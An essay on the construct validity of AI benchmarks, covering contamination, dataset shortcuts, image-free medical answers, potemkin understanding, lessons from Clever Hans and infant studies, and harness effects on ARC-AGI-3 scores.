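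In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. More evidence is then needed. Anxiety, but not ambition, would explain the results if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

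A benchmark score supports a claim about an ability only if the items represent that ability, the score predicts performance on related tasks, and researchers have ruled out other causes of a high score. Cronbach and Meehl treated the first condition as a separate kind of validity, but later writers usually count all three as parts of construct validity.

Correlations with other measures can show roughly how much of a test score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and we define creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative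 lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is $0.60^2 = 36\%$. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variance.

Cronbach and Meehl add that people can't validate a test together unless they roughly agree on what they are measuring. If one psychologist means open violence by "aggressiveness" and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them. Likewise, someone who holds the ability account of what it is to understand why ice floats may accept results that someone who holds the causal-model account rejects.

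### From one word problem to a headline

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine the validity of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. A typical problem might be: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" The table starts with a correct answer to this problem and ends with the kind of claim that appears in a headline, using an invented score of 95%.

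| Claim | What the claim needs | Does GSM8K supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 18 | A record of the output | Yes |
| It gets 95% of the test items right | A sound answer key and scoring rule | Yes |
| It would do as well on new problems of the same kind | No test items or close copies in the training data | No; performance dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions |
| It would do as well if the problems were reworded | Several versions of each problem | No |
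| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Separate measures of reading, arithmetic and reasoning | No, though its makers gave their own model a calculator |
| It can reason | Evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects | No |

Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but they are more doubtful about inferring logical reasoning from it. A claim that a benchmark score doesn't support may still be true. A model that proves new theorems can presumably reason through a grade-school word problem, but the evidence for that is its proofs, not its GSM8K score.

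Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each paper, 29 experts recorded how the benchmark was defined, built and defended, but the review did not test any models. While 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

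At least 27% of the benchmarks took some items from whatever source was convenient, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics competition. Because the competition forbids calculators, its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do on problems with harder arithmetic.

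These percentages describe what researchers wrote, and a test can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another, and they didn't cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The review shows that readers often have no stated reason to trust a benchmark's label, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

### Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning?

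Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" are accurate. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. But rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings from two benchmarks with the same label.

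The models' individual answers gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would get an item right, once assuming a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were about reasoning. The method can detect real differences, because the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalized refusing harmless ones.

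Desai and colleagues' result means that a high score on a typical reasoning benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge. The result held separately for models released before and after October 2024. It doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model, because some models are better than others at nearly everything, as in Krakauer's sample, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that general difference before comparing the labels.

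The scoring method also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. BBQ seems to be mislabelled as a test of social bias. One item reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias.

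### Contamination and near-copies

Even a well-labelled benchmark can give a misleading score if the model has encountered the items before. The simplest case is contamination, which critics suspected in the Microsoft study and which has since affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely reported benchmarks for software engineering tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark, partly because it was increasingly contaminated.

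A model can also assemble an answer from training items that have the same content in different words. For example, a problem about a florist who puts 12 tulips in each of 4 vases and sells 30 is a reworded version of the baker's problem. Developers who search the training data for matching text will not find this version. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such items semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched for them in data from the later stages of the language model Olmo 3's training, then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models further on natural and artificial duplicates.

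The training raised scores on the rest of the benchmark, including items the researchers had held back, but not on related benchmarks. Extra training on items merely on similar topics had no such effect. At realistic rates of contamination, duplicates could raise scores on the held-back items about as much as exact copies did.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar question about coaching for intelligence tests. If the coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, the higher score reflects something real, but if it improves only the test score, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. By that standard, the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found were mostly test preparation. Their result also weakens the common safeguard of keeping some benchmark items secret, which Bean and colleagues recommend, because semantic duplicates of the public items can raise scores on the secret ones too.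 Testing a model on a different benchmark for the same ability is a better check.

### The argument test that BERT nearly passed

A shortcut is a pattern in the dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-known example is BERT's success on the argument benchmark that Mitchell and Krakauer described.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset, which has 1,970 items. Each consists of a claim, a reason and two statements, one of which links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The test-taker must choose between "other search engines do not redirect to Google", which is correct, and "all other search engines redirect to Google". People without training in reasoning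 averaged 80%, and people with training averaged 91%.

BERT's best run reached 77%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised by this, because the items require knowledge about the world that BERT seemed unlikely to have. They found that in 64% of the items only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and that this statement was right 61% of the time. A system that always chose it, and guessed on the other items, would score

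$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 57\%$$

That is well short of 77%, but many other words gave similar hints. To find out how well BERT could score using such hints, Niven and Kao trained it with parts of the argument missing. They also corrected the dataset by adding a second version of each item with the opposite claim, which made the formerly wrong statement the right one. Any word that had hinted at the answer then appeared equally often in right and wrong statements.

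| What BERT could see | Best score, original items | Best score, corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both statements | 77% | 53% |
| Reason and statements | 75% | 50% |
| Claim and statements | 73% | 52% |
| Statements only | 71% | 50% |

BERT scored 71% when given only the two statements, which contain no argument to understand. With the complete argument and no usable hints, it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Together, these results are strong evidence that the original score came from hints rather than comprehension. Niven and Kao tested BERT and two simpler networks, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The same method can still be used on current models, by removing the information that the task requires and measuring how much of the score remains.

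### Medical diagnoses without the pictures

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, applied that method to medical benchmarks that pair a short case description with an image, such as an X-ray or photograph. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, it scored 87% with the images and 83% without them.

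These results alone don't show that GPT-5 was cheating, because the *JAMA* questions may not need their pictures. A doctor can often make a diagnosis from a good description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%. They also changed the options in ways that should not have affected a model that could make the diagnosis.

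| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 38% |
| Options in a new order | 71% | 32% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 91% | 20% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice the guessing rate. It lost this advantage when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so it must have been using something about the original set of options, perhaps because it had seen the published question. But its score with the image rose to 91%, which suggests it was also getting information from the images.

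In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They take this as a sign that the model relied on learned pairings of images and answers. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that only remembered the old answers would have got nearly all the altered questions wrong. They also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

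Later models showed the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were left out without telling them. Lucky guesses explain some of this, but not most of it. On a test with four options, a model that normally scores 80% would keep about 31% of that score by guessing at random.

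Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A system that has never received an image can't have learned to read X-rays, so a high score on that benchmark is very weak evidence that any other model can. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. Newer models may use images much better, but you couldn't tell from their scores on these benchmarks.

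### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Contamination and shortcuts are faults in particular datasets, and researchers could in principle remove them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam without these faults might still fail to measure a model's understanding, because it was written to catch human mistakes.

People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find this out. To make the point exact, let $f(x)$ be 1 if a person accepts $x$ as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

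$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

holds for every interpretation $f$ that people actually have. Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must then have the concept right. The guarantee doesn't extend to a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call that condition potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In effect, they have written out the missing premise of the argument from test scores, which is that success has the same explanation in a model as in a person.

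"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins by asking seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Their definitions were correct 94% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. They also answered about 27% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example incorrectly. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the errors on these questions so that 1 means guessing.

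GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then wrote a verse whose words didn't rhyme, and then said that the words didn't rhyme. In a separate test, models judged examples they had written themselves. GPT-4o's rate of disagreement with itself, doubled in a similar way, was 0.64, compared with 0.03 for o3-mini.

The study is good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misapply it. It is less convincing about how much the models differ from people. Plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misidentify an example, which is why teachers also set exercises. The researchers did try requiring several correct applications as well as a correct definition, and this made the models' later answers only modestly more reliable. But they judged from examples that people who understood the concepts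 would not make the same mistakes. Giving people the tasks would have been a better check. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat with newer ones.

### Failures that hide an ability

A benchmark score can also understate what a model understands. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker actually says. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines routinely neglect this distinction. A machine can fail a test because of something irrelevant to the ability being tested, just as it can match people for the wrong reasons.

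Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made the changes strong enough to fool networks that saw through a simulated retina, the pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.
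- Give people the machine's limits. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Give each the version of the task that suits it. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a picture up to a certain point, and then suddenly can't. Networks seemed to lack this sharp limit, but they showed it when researchers used pieces chosen for networks instead of pieces chosen for people.

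Some failures remain when people and machines are compared on equal terms. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Giving the networks human limits wouldn't have helped them, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone accepts the gap as a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that kind.

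Many of the failures recorded by language-model benchmarks are not clearly failures of understanding. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without it, far below the guessing rate, because it usually refused to answer. The scoring rule ranks this below GPT-5's 38%, but a good doctor would decline to diagnose a missing scan. Instructions alone can also change the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when they left the image out without saying so, although the questions and the model's knowledge were the same.

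The test itself may also be wrong. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. As a share of the whole benchmark, that is

$$0.276 \times 0.594 \approx 16\%$$

An excellent programmer could therefore lose up to about 16 points for correct work. A model that had seen the official solutions might pass the same faulty checks by reproducing those solutions, so the benchmark could underrate an able model and overrate a contaminated one. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

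### What critics have to show

A critic who cites a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability has to show that a system with the ability would probably have passed. Citing a high score as evidence of the ability likewise requires showing that a system without it would probably have failed. The critic should check that the scoring accepts every correct answer, count refusals separately from mistakes, and try more than one wording and format. If the task needs a calculator or room to write out steps, the model should have them, unless the claim is about what it can do without them.

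Critics also need a fair human comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers rarely question how they chose and scored the human equivalent. If people given the same instructions make the same mistakes, the mistakes can't show that the model lacks something people have. The main gap in the potemkin study is the lack of such a comparison. Critics should also say which model failed and when. GPT-4o's bad rhymes are weak evidence about a model released two years later, and GPT-5's medical scores are weak evidence that a later model can read scans.

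These requirements apply to claims about competence. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it performs, because that is what affects patients. If the model gives the right diagnosis but switches to a wrong one when someone reorders the options, the failure may not show a lack of medical understanding, but it is a good reason not to rely on the answer.

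## Controlled experiments from the study of infants and animals

Psychologists have to infer what infants and animals know from behavior such as a reach, a glance or a peck, and they have sometimes inferred far too much. The methods they developed in response also offer an alternative to plain scoring for language models. Researchers treat the claimed ability as a hypothesis, name a rival explanation for the same behavior, and look for a situation in which the two predict different results. Niven and Kao did this when they removed the verbal hints from the argument test given to BERT.

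Melanie Mitchell made the best-known case for using these methods on AI in a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and Mitchell published the argument in *AI Magazine* in 2026. The written version of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives six principles. In short:

1. Beware of your own tendency to see human qualities in what you study. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is actually terrified.
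2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behavior.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success carries over to new versions.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers, not only about how many are right.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Babies under nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, but they may know that it is there and be unable to plan the search.
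6. Study the mistakes, and welcome results that go against the hypothesis. GPT-4, for example, made more errors when the right answer was an unusual string of text than on an equivalent task with a more common answer, which reflects its training to predict text.

Mitchell thinks the second principle is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. The principles build on earlier papers. Michael Frank compared testing a language model to first contact with aliens, and pointed out that developmental psychologists like him have long asked the same questions about children, such as whether they understand other minds. Rane and colleagues took their principles from animal research and applied them to transitive inference, which means concluding from "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Carl" that Ann is taller than Carl.

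### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse named Hans became famous as a thinking animal. He answered questions about arithmetic, clocks, playing cards and music by tapping his hoof. People suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of cheating, but Hans could also answer when von Osten was away. A board that investigated that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether people were unknowingly giving Hans the answers.

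Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's description of one test. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number, so nobody but Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Across all the tests Pfungst reports in his book *Clever Hans*, the horse was right 90% to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner didn't.

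Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders to find out how the horse was getting the answers. Hans struggled to see the questioner, so Pfungst put the trials in which he might have succeeded in a separate category.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Large blinders | Small blinders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89% right (56 tests) | 82% right (44 tests) |
| Undecided | 18% right (11 tests) | 72% right (39 tests) |
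| No | 6% right (35 tests) | 24% right (25 tests) |

Hans did well in the large blinders whenever he could see the questioner, so they didn't simply upset him. The small blinders show how a careless control can mislead. Von Osten counted the undecided tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. By that count, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 tests (53%) and seemed not to need his eyes.

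Von Osten also ran experiments, to test his belief that Hans could hear questions people only thought, because thinking them produced faint sounds. Hans got 19 of 20 tests wrong when von Osten blocked the sound, for example with padded ear-muffs, and all 28 right when he let it through. But Pfungst found that Hans could answer with his ears covered, and even when Pfungst had not asked the question in any form. Von Osten knew which result his theory predicted, and his own signals to the horse had probably produced it.

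Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. Questioners bent slightly forward after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling the movement himself. Hans failed if the questioner suppressed the movement, and anyone who made it deliberately could get whatever answer they liked.

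Asking Hans more arithmetic questions, or harder ones, would not have exposed his reliance on cues as long as the questioner knew the answers. Likewise, adding more or harder items to a benchmark does not expose a shortcut that works on all of them. Hans's case also bears on the Microsoft study, in which the researchers followed up GPT-4's answers in conversation. Someone who knows the right answer may ask "are you sure?" only after a wrong one, and a model could learn to treat the question as a sign that its answer was wrong.

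Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies still pass peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

### Helpers and hinderers

Clever Hans is an easy case because the evidence clearly favored one explanation. A more typical dispute began in 2007, when Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that six- and ten-month-old babies prefer characters who help others. The babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a helper pushed the climber up, and in another a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both characters, nearly all the babies reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that babies judge others by how they behave.

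Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber in the videos bounced up and down when it reached the top, but never after the hinderer pushed it down. The babies might therefore have been choosing whichever character they associated with the enjoyable bouncing. To test this, Scarf and colleagues varied when the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition.

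| When the climber bounced | Prediction if babies judge helping | Prediction if babies like bouncing | Babies who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The first row repeats the 2007 arrangement. Both explanations predict the same choice there, so repeating that experiment could not have decided between them. The results in the other two rows support the bounce explanation. To prevent the kind of unintentional cueing that Pfungst found, Scarf and colleagues had parents keep their eyes closed while their baby chose, and the experimenter holding the tray did not know which character was which.

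Still, these groups are small. If 16 babies reached at random, 12 or more would pick the helper about 4% of the time. In 2015 Hamlin replied with new experiments, which suggested that subtle differences in Scarf's puppet shows might have kept the babies from seeing that the climber had a goal. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the original study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 babies reached for the helper.

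In the largest test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents and kept the results of 567. In the social condition, 49% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object instead of a climber, 56% preferred the character that pushed it up. If about half of the 567 were in the social condition, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the study would easily have detected a preference as strong as the one from 2007.

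Lucca and colleagues did not find the preference that both sides had been trying to explain, at least with this puppet show, so their result doesn't show that Scarf was right about the bounce. They conclude that the effect is weaker than people thought, absent, or slower to develop. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a different scene, with a ball, and measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for. It found a preference for helpers.

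Mitchell offers the dispute as an example of how scientists should argue, not as evidence about babies. It's a good example but a discouraging one, since 17 years of work didn't settle the question. Language models should be easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can give every version of a test to a fresh session of the same model, whereas a baby who has seen the climber bounce can't be tested as if they hadn't. But the researcher has less time, since companies withdraw models within a few years.

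### Altered alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell applied the third principle when they shuffled the alphabet in Webb and colleagues' analogy problems. Webb's team had found that GPT-3 beat people, or came close, on four sets of these problems, one of which used strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

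Suppose "b" and "u" swap places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If "auc" changes to "aud", then "stb" should change to "stv", because "v" now follows "b". A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer "stc". In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters.

People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell also varied the number-grid and short-story problems, and again found that in most cases people coped much better with the changes than the models did.

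These results are good evidence against the claim that GPT-3 had a general, humanlike ability to draw analogies. They are weaker evidence about why it failed, because Webb's team replied that the models' real difficulty was counting positions. A variation can affect a task's difficulty differently for a model than for people, and a researcher who applies the third principle without the fifth may mistake bad counting for an inability to see the analogy.

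### Right answers and unintended rules

Analogy problems have only a few plausible answers, and a correct one reveals little about how the solver found it. Mitchell's group tried to learn more by also asking solvers for the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles based on those that François Chollet designed to measure humanlike reasoning in machines. The set is built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

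Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three models and asked each for a grid and a rule in words. The models received the grids as numbers, with a code for each color. The team then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong. The last four columns of the table cover only the puzzles for which the model gave a correct grid.

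| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

Judged only by correct grids, o3 did slightly better than people, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that didn't capture the concept the puzzle was testing. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the middle color in a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. If the row is red, green, cyan, which the model receives as 2, 3, 8, the rule returns 3, and green is the correct answer. If the row is green, red, cyan, or 3, 2, 8, the rule still returns green, but the middle color is red.

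The real gap between people and models in this study could easily be smaller than the 20 points in the usual summary, which is that people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. The figure for people, 91%, leaves out the 19% of their rules that were unclear or missing. If all of the people who gave those answers had failed to understand the intended rule, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since someone can understand a puzzle and still type something vague.

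Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw colored pictures, so they couldn't have used a rule about the size of the color codes. Nobody has tested people on the number version. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but say they are disputing a different claim, that a high score on the number version shows humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, and it means the study is better evidence about the models than about how they differ from people.

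The stated rules may not reflect how the models solved the puzzles. In the number version, the rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of the cases the team could check, including many where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules more informative than a typical justification, but a model could still produce a grid by one method and state a rule that describes another. Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall percentages hardly changed.

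The share of correct grids overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as numbers, but understated it when they were given as images. With images, o3's best result fell to 29% correct grids, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini produced correct grids for 6% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify the rule and still produce the wrong grid.

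### Five uses of one rule

A person who really has a rule can do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test, which takes part of its name from the potemkin study. For each of 400 of Chollet's original puzzles, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new examples follows it
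- invent an example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The models scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary version of the puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%. The models also ranked differently when they had to pass all five tests. MiniMax beat Kimi on the ordinary version, 73% to 63%, but Kimi passed all five tests almost twice as often, 39% to 21%.

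Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests passes all of them less than half the time:

$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

To see whether the variety of tests mattered, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Asking one question of each of the five kinds exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five questions of the same kind. The difference is real but small, and it nearly disappears without the inventing task. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on these puzzles therefore reflected ordinary unreliability, which repeating one test would also have revealed.

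The team also compared the models' answers with the output of programs the models had written. When a model's program solved the original puzzle but the model answered another of the tests incorrectly, its wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. Beger and colleagues describe this as models contradicting rules that they have stated correctly. The low figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a wrong answer always conflicts with a fully correct rule. But it does rule out the explanation that the models were consistently following a slightly different rule of their own.

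The study most needs a human comparison. Team members checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but nobody gave people the five tests. Many people who find these puzzles easy couldn't write a program for the rule, and writing the program was the hardest test for every model on the new puzzles. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings. The 1% to 8% result is good evidence that these models, on those settings, could not reliably use a new rule in many ways, but it is weaker evidence about whether they had grasped the rule.

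### Games without instructions

Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces fixed puzzles with the unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra played. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, which makes it hard to succeed by recalling an answer. The score depends on the number of actions taken as well as on winning. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, measured how many actions about 500 members of the public needed, and compares each model with the median person who finished the level. A system that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves therefore scores badly.

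ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra later scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

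ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes, which are all it carries forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

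| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with software that preserved its reasoning than at the highest setting without it. Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper. The 99.9% run, which did so, cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run, which did not, cost about $26,000.

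Each ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra is therefore a score for the model with a particular harness, not for the model alone. Other models' scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. With Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its listed score of 30.16%.

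Which score is fairer depends on the claim. The people in the comparison group remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, but under the standard harness Astra lost its earlier reasoning after every move and had to rely on its notes. The higher score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, since the lower one mostly measures how well it takes notes. The standard harness is the right choice for comparing different companies' models under equal conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

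With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even when they succeeded. This is how the second principle should work, because the sceptical hypothesis led to a definite prediction and the result contradicted it.

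In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans. One line, for example, recorded that on turn 5 the player was in a certain position, carrying nothing and facing west. Someone playing by trial and error would have little use for such notes, so they are some evidence that Astra was playing another way.

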